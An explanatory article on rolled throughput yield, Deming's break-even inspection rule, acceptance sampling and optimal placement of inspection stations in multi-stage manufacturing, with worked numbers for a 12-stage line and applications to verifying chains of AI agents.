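# Rolled throughput yield and inspection placement in multi-stage manufacturing, with lessons for chains of AI agents

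## How yield multiplies across the stages of a process

Rolled throughput yield (RTY) is the probability that a unit passes through every stage of a process correctly the first time. Manufacturers use it for lines on which a product goes through many operations, such as assembling a circuit board or printing and cutting labels. Even if each operation succeeds nearly every time, the line can still spoil a large share of what enters it, because the chances of success multiply. A manufacturer can improve the stages, or inspect the work along the way to avoid spending further effort on units that are already bad. Since the 1960s, quality engineers have studied where on a line to inspect, how often, and what to do with the units that fail. The same questions now arise for software in which one AI model works from the output of another.

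### Stages, defects and yields

A stage is one step of a process that takes the previous step's output as its input. A defect is a departure from specification. Valentine (2024), in the trade journal PCB007 Magazine, distinguishes defects from defectives, which are whole units unfit for use. A single unit can have several defects, so five defects may be spread across five units or all be in one.

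When a unit fails at a stage, the factory can scrap it (discard it and lose what it has spent on it so far) or rework it, which means redoing the unit, or the stages that produced it, so that it can go on. Three measures of yield treat these outcomes differently:

- First-pass yield belongs to one stage. It is the share of units that leave the stage correct without scrap, rework or repair.
- Final yield belongs to the whole line. It is the number of good units out divided by the number of units in, and reworked units count as good.
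- Rolled throughput yield also belongs to the whole line, but it counts only the units that were right first time at every stage.

First-pass yield was the clear measure of competitiveness in the chip industry before Six Sigma, the quality programme Motorola began in the 1980s. Quality Magazine's *Leadership for manufacturing in the 21st century* includes a contributor's recollection that domestic yields were in the 40 percent range, while foreign competitors had yields in the 80 and 90 percent ranges and chips that cost half as much.

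Sources use these names differently. ISSSP, a society of Six Sigma practitioners, uses "First Time Yield" for good units out divided by units in, which is final yield under the definitions above. Valentine uses the same name for the share of units that pass a single process without defects, which is first-pass yield. Anyone comparing two factories' figures first has to find out which definition each factory uses.

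### The product formula

Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page for statistical software, follows a batch of 1,000 labels through three stages. Printing produces 950 acceptable labels, laminating produces 800 from those 950, and cutting produces 700 from those 800. The first-pass yields are 950/1,000, 800/950 and 700/800, or about 95, 84 and 88 percent. When these fractions are multiplied, the 950s and 800s cancel, leaving 700/1,000, or 70 percent.

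Written generally, for a line of n stages with first-pass yields y₁ to yₙ:

RTY = y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ

The formula is the chain rule of probability. The chance that a unit is right at both of the first two stages equals the chance that it is right at the first, times the chance that it is right at the second given that it was right at the first. Each later stage adds a factor, conditional on the unit being right at every stage before it. If each yᵢ is the yield among units that arrive at stage i free of defects, the product is exact and requires no assumption about how failures at one stage relate to failures at another. The label example meets this condition because only acceptable labels reach the next machine.

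The product of the yields falls quickly even when no single yield looks alarming. Florida International University's *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), a set of lecture slides, describes a line of ten operations with yields between 0.82 and 0.95. After the third operation 72 percent of units are still clean, after the fifth 49 percent, and after the tenth 27 percent.

### The Poisson form

Factories often count defects rather than defective units. For example, an inspector may count the bad solder joints across a batch of circuit boards, each of which may have hundreds of joints. To convert this count to a yield, suppose that each unit has N opportunities for a defect and that each opportunity independently produces one with a small probability p. The average number of defects per unit is then d = Np. The probability that a unit has no defects is (1 − p)ᴺ, or (1 − d/N)ᴺ, which approaches exp(−d)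 as N grows with d fixed. This is the probability of zero events in a Poisson distribution with mean d, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

In the Florida slides, an operation with 5 defects in 467 units has 0.0107 defects per unit and a yield of exp(−0.0107), or 0.98935. Assuming that each defect is on a different unit gives 0.98929. The two figures are close because, at such a low defect rate, two defects seldom occur on the same unit.

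They differ when defects are common. Ed Bales, who spent 47 years at Motorola, told Cole in *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma* about the television business that Motorola sold to Matsushita in 1974. Within 18 months, with the same workforce, defects fell from about 125 per 100 sets to 25. Subtracting the initial 1.25 defects per set from 1 gives a negative number, which can't be a yield. If the defects were spread randomly across the sets, the Poisson form gives the share of defect-free sets as exp(−1.25), or 29 percent, before the change and exp(−0.25), or 78 percent, after it.

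For a whole line the exponents add:

RTY ≈ exp(−d₁) × exp(−d₂) × … × exp(−dₙ) = exp(−total defects per unit)

Inverting the formula gives total defects per unit as −ln RTY. A second ten-operation example in the slides applies the method to raw counts. Defects per unit range from 0.0096 at the best operation to 0.150 at the worst and sum to 0.739, so the RTY is exp(−0.739), or 0.478. No operation has a yield below 86 percent, yet fewer than half the units pass through all ten without a defect. The slides also take the tenth root of 0.478 to get a normalised yield of 0.929, which is the yield each of ten identical operations would need to give the same RTY. Normalised yield can be used to compare lines of different lengths.

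In this second example, the yields are calculated from different numbers of units, from 234 at one operation to 1,202 at another. Nobody followed a single batch down the line, whereas Minitab did so with its labels. The 0.478 is therefore an estimate that assumes the operations are independent, which the label count did not need to assume.

### Final yield and the hidden factory

In the label example, the factory threw away every rejected label, so final yield and RTY were both 70 percent. The two figures differ once it starts to rework rejects.

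iSixSigma's *What is rolled throughput yield?* gives an example of four stages, each with a first-pass yield of 85 percent. If 100 units enter the first stage, 15 fail, and workers fix them on the spot so that all 100 go on. The same happens at the other three stages, so 100 good units leave the line and final yield is 100 percent. RTY is 0.85 to the fourth power, or 0.522. The workers made 60 repairs, which fell on about 48 of the units if failures at the four stages are independent. A manager who looks only at units in and units out would miss all of these repairs.

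Scrap narrows the gap between final yield and RTY but doesn't close it. In ISSSP's worked example, 300 units enter a line with some stages in parallel. The line scraps 25 and ships 275, a final yield of 92 percent. It also reworks units 70 times, and its RTY is 0.704. ISSSP would also count failures on the second pass, which may lower the yield of a stage that passes 85 of 100 units at the first attempt to 80 percent. This variant counts more of the wasted work, but it is no longer the probability that a unit passes the first time.

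Quality engineers call this unrecorded repair work the hidden factory. The idea comes from Armand Feigenbaum, author of *Total Quality Control*. Walsh's *How to find and fix hidden factories* traces it to a General Electric plant in the early 1960s, where by one account 30 percent of the activity Feigenbaum observed was unplanned and did nothing for the customer. In a 1994 IndustryWeek interview, *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on the Cost of Quality and the Hidden Factory*, he defined the hidden factory as "that part of your organization that exists to do bad work" and estimated that it tied up 20 to 40 percent of total capacity at many American companies. He based this range on experience and described no survey. He also thought that 10 or 15 years of computerisation had made the problem worse, because companies had automated their waste.

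Feigenbaum discussed capacity and cost in the interview, but not yield. Later Six Sigma teaching linked the hidden factory to yield. Dummies' *How to measure yield for Six Sigma* describes a tyre-inflation process with a final yield of 0.986 and a first-time yield of 0.707, and calls the difference, 27.9 percent of production, the hidden factory. This difference is the share of units that needed extra work, whereas Feigenbaum estimated the capacity used by extra work, which also depends on how much work each unit needed. In the four-stage example, the difference is 48 points, but if a repair takes as long as the original operation, the 60 repairs on top of 400 operations use only 13 percent of the line's working time.

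### Motorola and the origin of the metric

RTY is a standard part of Six Sigma, which began at Motorola. Bales dates the start to 1985, when Bill Smith, a quality engineer whose managers would not listen to him, took a new way of measuring quality to the chief executive, Bob Galvin. Motorola spread the method through the company from 1986 and won the first Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1988. A first-person account on iSixSigma, evidently by Smith's collaborator Mikel Harry, is mostly about design margins and dates Smith's concept to 1984.

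RTY expresses a problem that Smith had noticed. According to John Ramberg's May 2000 article in Quality Digest, Smith saw that systems failed far more often than the final product test predicted. He blamed processes that drifted off target and growing complexity, which multiplied the opportunities for failure. Ramberg adds that Wernher von Braun had seen the effect of complexity in the US space programme, where a system that depended on many parts working would probably fail unless each part was almost perfect.

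None of these three accounts mentions rolled throughput yield, and Ramberg lists defects per unit among the older measures that Six Sigma adopted. The term was in ordinary use by March 2000, when Quality Digest published a teaching dialogue in which a character explains why Six Sigma uses it. The recollections therefore support Motorola as the source of the Six Sigma programme and its reasoning about complexity, but they do not establish who first multiplied stage yields under this name, or whether it happened at Motorola.

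### What the product assumes

The Florida slides list two easily violated assumptions beside the formulas: process steps are independent, and defects fall at random across units. ISSSP states the first as the condition that defects made in one operation do not influence those made in another.

Suppose two stages each pass 90 of 100 units, and every unit goes through both. Multiplying the yields gives 0.81, which is correct if the failures are independent, because 81 units then pass both stages. If the same 10 units fail both times, 90 units pass both stages and 0.81 is too low. If 20 different units fail, 80 pass both stages and 0.81 is slightly too high. The last two results are wrong because the second yield was measured on all 100 units, including those that had already failed the first stage. When the same 10 units fail both times, all 90 units that passed the first stage also pass the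 second, so the second yield should be 1.00, and 0.90 × 1.00 gives the correct 0.90.

In practice, the more likely error comes from the same units failing at more than one stage. A poor batch of raw material or a design that is hard to build can cause trouble at several stages. Rework can too. Valentine notes that it often stresses a product in ways that normal production does not and makes it more prone to early failure, so a unit fixed at stage one may be more likely to fail at stage three. In the four-stage example, if the same 15 units failed every time, the true RTY would be 0.85 instead of 0.522, with the same 60 repairs.

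The dialogue in Quality Digest compares two lines that make the same product, which has ten critical characteristics. Each line produces five defects in 100 opportunities, or ten units. On one line the defects fall on five different units, so the unit yield is 50 percent. On the other, all five fall on one unit, so the unit yield is 90 percent. At $100 a repair, both lines have the same repair cost, and the dialogue concludes that RTY follows labour and rework cost better than unit yield does. This is true of an RTY calculated from defect counts, since both lines have 0.5 defects per unit and therefore an RTY of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. But 0.61 is not the chance that a unit is free of defects on either line. Defect counts are a sound guide to the amount of repair work even when defects cluster, but they give the share of clean units only when defects don't cluster.

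That may be part of why practitioners have become less enthusiastic about the metric. The "Ask Dr. Mikel Harry" column on iSixSigma calls RTY "an excellent instructional concept" but says many companies drop it after a short time because it is impractical for a relatively complex process. The column recommends defect counts for reporting.

### A line of twelve stages

The following sections all use the same example, a line of 12 stages. Each stage has a first-pass yield of 0.95, and failures at different stages are independent. Processing a unit at a stage costs 1, in any currency, whether or not the unit is already defective. An inspection, or check, accepts or rejects a unit and costs 0.5 anywhere on the line.

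With no checks, the RTY is 0.95¹², or 0.540. The Poisson form gives nearly the same answer, exp(−0.6) = 0.549, because 12 stages with 0.05 defects per unit each add up to 0.6 defects per unit. Of 100 units that enter, 95 are free of defects after the first stage, 74 after the sixth and 54 after the twelfth. The factory spends 1,200 on processing them, and about 281 of that is spent on units that already have a defect when the stage begins.

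If the true failures were not independent, an average yield of 0.95 at each stage could give an RTY anywhere from 0.40, when no unit fails more than once, to 0.95, when the same few units fail at every stage. The 0.540 therefore depends on the assumption of independence as well as on the stage yields.

Longer lines need much better stages. One hundred stages at 99 percent have an RTY of 0.37, lower than 12 stages at 95 percent.

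| First-pass yield of each stage | RTY over 12 stages | RTY over 100 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.540 | 0.006 |
| 0.98 | 0.785 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 0.886 | 0.366 |
| 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.819 |

A March 2007 article in Quality Digest uses an increase in yield from 0.98 to 0.998 to explain why Motorola set its targets in error rates. The increase is only 1.84 percent, which hardly seems large enough to matter, but it cuts errors tenfold. Either description is adequate for a single stage. Over 100 stages, however, the same change raises the rolled throughput yield from 13 percent to 82 percent, because the exponent in the Poisson form is the sum of the error rates.

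A chain of AI agents is a sequence of model calls or agents in which each works from the output of the one before. A model call is one request to an AI model and its answer; an agent is a model that can take several actions, such as searching files or running code, before returning a result. One agent might extract the dates from a contract, a second work out the deadlines and a third draft the notices. If the first gets a date wrong, the deadline will be wrong even if the second calculates perfectly. People therefore apply the same multiplication: 12 calls that are each right 95 percent of the time give a correct result 54 percent of the time, provided that every call has to be right and that the calls fail independently. Neither condition can be assumed. Not every call has to be right if a later agent can repair an earlier error, as a cutting machine cannot do for a misprinted label. The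 calls may not fail independently either, because the same model may do the work at several stages, and a document that confuses it once may confuse it again.

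## When an inspection pays for itself

Checking units early on the 12-stage line would avoid some of the processing wasted on units that are already defective, but the factory would also pay to check many good ones. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs, what a missed defect costs and how common defects are.

### The all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in postwar Japan, combined these three quantities into a rule in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1986). He had in mind a factory deciding whether to test the parts it buys. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives the calculation. Let p be the fraction of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. A replacement part costs k. The average cost per part is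 then:

- with every part inspected, k₁ + pk
- with no parts inspected, p(k₂ + k)

The factory has to replace defective parts either way, so pk appears in both expressions and cancels. Inspection is cheaper if k₁ < pk₂, that is, if p > k₁/k₂. The factory should inspect every part if p is above this ratio, called the break-even quality, and none if p is below it.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays $0.30 to test an integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set that contains a bad one, so testing saves money only if more than 1% of circuits are bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested them all, losing just under $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Mistakes occur in one transaction in 1,000, twice the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so the store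 should check every transaction.

In the 12-stage line, p is 0.05 at each stage and k₁ is 0.5, so a check pays for itself if an escaped defect costs more than 0.5/0.05, or 10. Suppose a final test would catch the defect anyway and the factory scraps rejected units. A unit spoiled at stage one wastes 11 more stages of work, so k₂ is 11. A check after stage one costs 0.5 and saves 0.05 × 11, or 0.55, per unit on average, so it barely pays for itself and would lose money if it cost 0.6. If there were no final test and a defect cost 100 once it reached a customer, the same check would prevent an average loss of 5 per unit, ten times its cost.

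It may seem odd that the rule never recommends inspecting half the units. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, derived the same threshold two decades before Deming's book, and their algebra explains why. If a factory inspects n units from a lot of N, it pays nk₁ for the inspections and expects to lose (N − n)pk₂ on the units it doesn't inspect. The total is:

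Npk₂ + n(k₁ − pk₂)

The first term doesn't depend on n, and the second changes by the same amount, k₁ − pk₂, with each extra inspection. The total is therefore lowest when the factory inspects every unit if this amount is negative, and no units if it is positive.

### The assumptions behind it

SPC for Excel lists four conditions for Deming's version of the rule:

- The factory is considering only one part.
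- It tests the final product before the product leaves.
- A defective part always makes the product fail this test, and a good part never does.
- The factory has a supply of parts to replace the defective ones.

The calculation also assumes that inspections are always right (a later section covers inspectors that make mistakes) and that the factory knows p, which stays constant.

The second condition keeps k₂ small. Because the final test catches the bad part, k₂ covers dismantling, repairing and retesting the product, and a factory can calculate that cost from its own records. Without a final test, k₂ must also include the harm done after sale. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) accepts the rule's logic but objects that the cost of this harm is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

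The objection matters less when p is far from the threshold. A factory can check this by calculating the break-even value of k₂, which is k₁/p. For the television maker it is $2,000 per bad circuit, so the estimate of $30 could be 60 times too low without changing the decision. The department store has a much smaller margin, since it estimates that a mistake costs $500 and checking stops paying below $250. The line has the smallest margin. Its k₂ is 11 and the break-even value is 10, so an error of about 10 percent in k₁, k₂ or p could reverse the decision.

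### When sampling beats both extremes

The more serious objection concerns p. Before Deming, factories commonly used acceptance sampling to decide what to do with a delivery. An inspector takes n units at random from a lot and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective. Otherwise the factory rejects the lot, which may mean returning it or inspecting every remaining unit. Deming called this a waste of money, and he was right if p is known and constant, because the number of defects in the sample then has no bearing on the number in the rest of the lot and can't improve the decision.

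But processes drift, and Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, assumes that every process eventually goes out of control and produces poor lots until someone notices and adjusts it. He agrees that if such lots never occurred, a producer whose normal quality is good enough should accept everything uninspected. To protect against the bad lots, the producer has to sample every lot and sometimes reject a normal one.

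The protection a sample gives depends on its size. Under one of Hald's plans, the inspector samples 33 units and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. This plan accepts about 96 percent of lots that are 1 percent defective, half of those that are 5 percent defective and 14 percent of those that are 10 percent defective. A larger plan, which samples 313 units and allows 15 defectives, also accepts half the lots at 5 percent, but it accepts almost all lots at 1 percent and fewer than 1 percent of lots at 10 percent. Engineers plot the chance of acceptance against the defect rate as an operating characteristic curve. The ideal curve drops from certain acceptance to certain rejection at a single defect rate. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector can achieve this only by examining the whole lot.

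Sampling plans are labeled by their AQL, or acceptable quality limit, which is the worst quality that a plan will pass 95 percent of the time. Buyers often overestimate the protection because, Baudin says, most people take the AQL for the worst quality that can get through. A plan that takes five units and allows no defectives has an AQL of 1 percent, but it passes 59 percent of lots that are 10 percent defective.

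To see how drift affects cost, suppose a stage in the 12-stage line delivers its work in lots of 1,000. The average defect rate is still 0.05, but 80 percent of lots are 1 percent defective and the other 20 percent are 21 percent defective. An escaped defect costs 10, so at the average rate, inspecting everything costs as much as inspecting nothing. The factory could instead take Hald's sample of 33 from each lot and inspect the rest only if it finds more than one defective item.

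| Policy | Cost per good lot | Cost per bad lot | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | 100 | 2,100 | 500 |
| Inspect everything | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Sample 33, then decide | 130 | 506 | 205 |
| Know each lot's quality in advance | 100 | 500 | 180 |

The sample costs only 16.5 per lot and nearly always distinguishes the two kinds of lot, so it captures most of what the factory would gain from perfect knowledge. This advantage depends on the lots falling on both sides of the break-even quality. If every lot were between 1 and 4 percent defective, the right decision would always be to inspect nothing, so sampling would add cost without changing the decision.

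Chernoff and Ray treat the general case, in which the factory doesn't know p and has to learn it by inspecting. After each unit, the inspector compares the number of defectives found so far with a limit that rises as the inspection goes on. If the number is at or below the limit, the inspector stops and sends out the lot, and otherwise continues. The early inspections may cost more than they save directly, but the factory learns from them whether later ones are worthwhile.

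A sample can be efficient without being exactly the ideal size. Hald found that when quality varies continuously from lot to lot, a sample between half and twice the ideal size still has an efficiency of at least 0.88, measured by the avoidable cost. He concluded that choosing the right model of the process was more important than knowing its parameters precisely.

Deming's advice was closer to this than the phrase "all or none" suggests. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough units to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance around a steady level. Someone following Deming therefore also samples, to find out whether the rule applies. The remaining disagreement is over whether the sample should determine what happens to the lot it came from. It should when lots differ as much as those in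 the table.

At very low defect rates, sampling stops being useful even as a warning. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and now sends 1,000 parts a day. If the supplier's performance hasn't changed, an uninspected lot has a 99.6 percent chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts raises this to 99.7 percent, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9 percent. Baudin recommends accepting such lots without inspection. If a defective part turns up, the buyer should treat it as evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and inspect every part until the supplier has solved the problem.

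### Whether late discovery multiplies the cost

The popular rule of thumb that a defect costs ten times more to fix at each later stage could at most describe a few broad phases, such as receiving a part, assembling it, testing the product and selling it. It can't be true of stages as small as those in the 12-stage line, because a defect that cost 1 to fix after stage one would cost 100 billion after stage twelve. If the rule did hold at every stage, k₂ would be enormous at the start of any long process, and early inspection would nearly always pay.

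In physical assembly, there is good reason to expect the cost to rise across such phases, even if not tenfold, because other work has enclosed the bad part or come to depend on it. Baudin follows a bad part through a factory. At receiving, someone can set it aside. At assembly, it interrupts the work, particularly if workers have put together kits of matching parts. At final test, the whole product has to go to a repair area, where technicians may have to take it apart. After sale, the part may injure someone.

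Wasted processing, however, rises only in proportion to the number of stages. In the 12-stage line, the factory wastes one stage's worth of processing if it scraps a bad unit after stage one, and 12 stages' worth if it scraps the unit at the end.

The same argument is common in software, where a mistake in the requirements can spread into the design, the code and the tests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for it to the work of Barry Boehm, a software engineer who reported the effect in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His figures came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, and they rose about a hundredfold before delivery on the larger projects. In 1980, Boehm published data suggesting that the rise was smaller on small projects.

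Much of the later evidence for rising repair costs is weaker than it looks. Menzies and colleagues examined a table in a 2004 report by Stecklein and colleagues that lists nine sources on the cost of software errors. Only Boehm's book was based on real project data. Four entries were fictitious examples, and the neatest series, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, came from a source that gave no data. Yet when Menzies and colleagues asked working programmers about common beliefs, the programmers agreed most with the claim that requirements errors cost most to fix in production and least early in development.

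They then tested the belief on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time by the minute and recorded when each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the figures include time spent looking for defects as well as fixing them. The median for a coding error was 10 minutes in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing with users. For a requirements error, it was 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing.

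The only statistically significant increase was threefold. Errors from the planning phase took 8 minutes each to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Fix times varied so widely that the study could easily have missed a real increase of 50 or 100 percent, but it is much less likely to have missed a tenfold increase at every phase.

All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method that requires frequent reviews and careful records, and most were small, with a median length of about two months. The data also stop at delivery, so they don't include the cost of defects that reach customers. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still exist in very large systems, or that modern tools and methods have reduced it elsewhere. Either way, a team can't take k₂ from a rule of thumb. In these projects, removing a defect late took about as much effort as removing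 it early, so early reviews would need another justification, such as catching defects that testing would never find.

### Spending a limited number of checks

Deming's rule treats all units alike because it applies when nothing distinguishes them before inspection. When there are clues, such as unusual machine readings, the factory can use selective checking. Each unit then has its own probability of being defective, and the factory should check the units for which this probability exceeds k₁/k₂. If it can make only a fixed number of checks, it should start with the units where a check is expected to prevent the most loss.

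AI agents can provide such a clue by disagreeing. Several agents answer the same yes-or-no question, the majority decides, and a verifier (the program, model or person that performs a check) can overrule the decision. Saving the verifier for close votes seems sensible. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this works. They computed the probability of every possible pattern of nine votes from error rates they had chosen, without running any agents.

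In one model, nine agents vote on each case. Each agent is normally wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, but in 10 percent of cases all nine work from the same misleading evidence, and each is wrong 80 percent of the time. The verifier is wrong 2 percent of the time in either situation. Without checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57 percent of cases. Checking every 5–4 or 6–3 vote covers 26 percent of cases and reduces the error rate to 7.93 percent, while checking the same number at random reduces it only to 9.06 percent.

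Most of that advantage comes from the 5–4 votes. By the paper's formula, the majority is wrong in 26 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of 6–3 votes and 10 percent of unanimous ones. A check removes 24 percentage points of error from a 5–4 vote and 8 points from a unanimous vote. If there is no cap on the number of checks, Deming's rule can be applied to each kind of vote separately. Every vote is worth checking when k₁/k₂ is below 0.08, and none is when it is above 0.24. Choosing which votes to check helps only between these values. With the 12-stage line's costs of 0.5 per check and 10 per error, the ratio is 0.05, so the verifier should check every vote.

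The result reverses if the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 90 percent of the time instead of 80. Checking the close votes then leaves an error of 9.98 percent, while the same number of random checks leaves 9.41 percent. Random checks do better because nine agents with the same bad evidence now often all choose the wrong answer. Unanimous wrong votes make up 3.9 percent of all cases and unanimous correct votes about 12 percent, so nearly a quarter of unanimous decisions are wrong. Ranking the votes by how much error a check is expected to remove puts the unanimous ones first and reduces the error to 6.73 percent.

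Checks help much less if the bad evidence also misleads the verifier. Suppose the verifier always fails when the agents share bad evidence. In the original case, with agents wrong 80 percent of the time, checking every vote then leaves an error of 11.80 percent, slightly worse than no checks. Checking only the 5–4 votes, about 8 percent of cases, still lowers the error to 10.39 percent.

These percentages follow from the chosen error rates, and the study doesn't show which rates real agents have. It does show that a close vote reliably signals doubt only when agents rarely make the same mistake. Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling cases with known answers from every kind of vote, including unanimous ones, and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. Like Deming's buyer, a team has to keep sampling the work it doesn't plan to inspect, because checking only close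 votes won't reveal how often unanimous ones are wrong.

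## Where to place inspections along a line

A factory can use Deming's rule to decide whether a single check is worth its cost. But a 12-stage line could have a check after any stage, and the value of each check depends on where the others are. If the factory has just checked every unit after stage five, a check after stage six can find only defects made at stage six.

Engineers call the choice of positions the inspection allocation problem. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) lists seven questions that an inspection plan has to answer, including how many units to inspect, where to set the limit between acceptable and defective, whether to repeat a doubtful inspection and what to do with rejected units. Allocation models mostly concern another of the seven, whether to inspect after a given stage. *Allocation of quality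 control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) divides the problem into two versions, one in which the factory chooses both the number and the positions of its inspection stations, and one in which the number is fixed and it chooses only the positions.

### Early checks and late checks

Four costs depend on the plan: processing units, inspecting them, scrapping the bad ones (less any scrap value) and dealing with defects that escape.

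Suppose that the factory checks every unit once, at the end of the 12-stage line, that the checks are always correct, and that rejected units have no salvage value. No defective units escape, so the only costs are processing and checking. Each unit that enters the line costs 12 to process and 0.5 to check, and 54 percent of units are good, so the cost per good unit is 12.5/0.540, or 23.1.

The factory could add one more check along the way. An early check finds few defective units but saves a lot of work on each. A late check finds many more, but by then the factory has already spent most of the money. For every 100 units that enter the line, the added check costs 50 and has these effects:

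| Added check after stage | Defective units found | Saving on each | Total saving | Saving less cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 9.5 | 135.5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 26.5 | 6.5 | 172.2 | 122.2 |
| 9 | 37.0 | 3.5 | 129.4 | 79.4 |
| 11 | 43.1 | 1.5 | 64.7 | 14.7 |

Removing a unit early saves the cost of the stages it skips, plus 0.5 for the final check. A single added check works best after stage six, where it lowers the cost per good unit to 20.9. Two added checks, after stages four and eight, lower it to 20.6. Adding three, after stages three, six and nine, brings it back to 20.9. Checking after every stage costs 25.5 per good unit, more than using the final check alone.

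All these plans produce 54 good units from every 100, because a check removes defective units but doesn't make any good ones. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore also has the lowest cost per good unit.

### Finding the cheapest plan

With the final check fixed, there are 11 places for an optional check, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible plans. A computer can easily try them all, but the number doubles with every extra stage. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop avoided trying every plan by using dynamic programming, which solves short versions of a problem first and builds the full solution from them. Leon White took the same approach in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) for a line on which inspectors replace defective items with good ones.

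White's 1967 working paper, *Shortest route models for the allocation of inspection effort*, presents the method in the form that is easiest to follow. Each possible inspection point is a node in a graph. An edge from node m to node n represents processing units from stage m + 1 to stage n, with no inspection until n. The edge's length is the cost of doing so, and the cheapest plan is the shortest route from the first node to the last.

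In the 12-stage line, the share of units still free of defects after stage m is 0.95ᵐ. If the factory checks at m, only these units go on. The cost of the road from m to n, per unit that entered the line, is then:

c(m, n) = 0.95ᵐ × (n − m + 0.5)

Let F(n) be the lowest cost of getting through stage n with a check there. F(0) is 0, and for every later stage:

F(n) = the minimum, over all m before n, of F(m) + c(m, n)

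1. Start with the short lines. For a line that ends at stage four, the cheapest plan has no earlier check, so F(4) is 4.5. An extra check after stage two would raise this to 4.76.
2. Work forward, using the saved answers. For stage eight, a plan with no earlier check costs 8.5. If the last check was after stage four, the cost is F(4) + 0.815 × 4.5, or 8.17, and no other position is cheaper. F(8) is therefore 8.17, and the planner notes that the previous check was at four.
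3. Continue to the end. For stage 12, the cheapest choice is to have made the previous check after stage eight, at a cost of 8.17 + 0.663 × 4.5, or 11.15.
4. Trace the notes backwards, from 12 to 8 to 4. These are the positions of the checks, and 11.15/0.540 gives the cost of 20.6 per good unit.

The calculation evaluates 78 possible stretches between consecutive inspections instead of 2,048 complete plans. This works because later costs don't depend on what was inspected before the last perfect inspection. If that inspection was after stage four, for example, later costs are the same whether or not there was another after stage two.

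The final check can be optional. White's map has an extra node for the customer after the last stage, and the road to it carries the cost of any defects made since the last check. If the factory last checked after stage eight, 18.5 percent of the units that reach the end are defective, so a final check is worthwhile when an escaped defect costs more than 0.5/0.185, or about 2.7. The version published in 1969 also covers a factory with a limited number of inspectors. Here, the planner makes one copy of the map for each inspector and moves to the next copy whenever the route uses an inspector.

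In a note on the published version, Kao (1976) found that it left out the cost of processing spoiled units after the last check. Correcting this didn't change the best plan in White's example. Kao also proposed measuring wasted work differently. White had counted only work done on a unit after it was spoiled, but Kao wanted to count nearly all the work done since the previous check, including work done while the unit was still good.

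White's measure is the better guide to placement because it leaves out work done before the defect existed, which no inspection could have saved. By Kao's measure, waste and checking on the 12-stage line cost 5.2 per unit entered with only a final check, and 4.6 with a check after every stage. Checking after every stage therefore looks cheaper by Kao's measure, although it actually costs the factory more.

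### When a check can miss defects

If inspectors make mistakes, the planner needs to know more than the position of the last check and has to track the probability that a unit is defective, which rises at every stage and falls at every check. Suppose an inspector at stage four accepts one in five defective units and never rejects a good one. Before the check, 18.5 percent of units are defective. Afterwards, 4.4 percent of the accepted units are still defective, and this figure would be lower with another check after stage two.

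Eppen and Hurst solved this version in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). In their model, inspectors can also reject good units, and the factory removes every rejected unit. They showed that a graph of the lowest achievable cost against the probability that the incoming unit is defective consists of connected straight segments whose slope never increases.

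Any fixed plan has one expected cost for a good incoming unit and another for a defective one. Its average cost weights these two by the probability of a defect, so it changes in a straight line as that probability rises. The cheapest plan at each probability is the one whose line is lowest there.

Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy is usually, but not always, a simple threshold at each stage, with inspection above a certain probability of a defect and none below it. The exceptions arise because the planner compares two such bent curves at each stage, one for inspecting now and one for sending the unit on, and these curves can cross more than once.

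False alarms also affect what an inspection plan should minimise, because rejecting good units can reduce spending simply by lowering output. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) therefore minimises the cost per good unit accepted by the customer.

### Why each stage gets a full check or none

Every plan so far inspects either all units or none at a given stage. For a single check, the all-or-none rule applies again because each extra inspection changes the total cost by the same amount.

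The fraction of units inspected at one stage affects the value of inspecting at the others, but if the factory changes only one fraction, total cost changes linearly. It can therefore move that fraction to 0 or 1, whichever is cheaper, without raising the cost. By doing this at one stage after another, it can turn any plan into one that inspects every unit or none at each stage and costs no more. Lindsay and Bishop established this all-or-none result for lines that scrap defective units, and White established it in 1966, under certain conditions, for lines that replace them.

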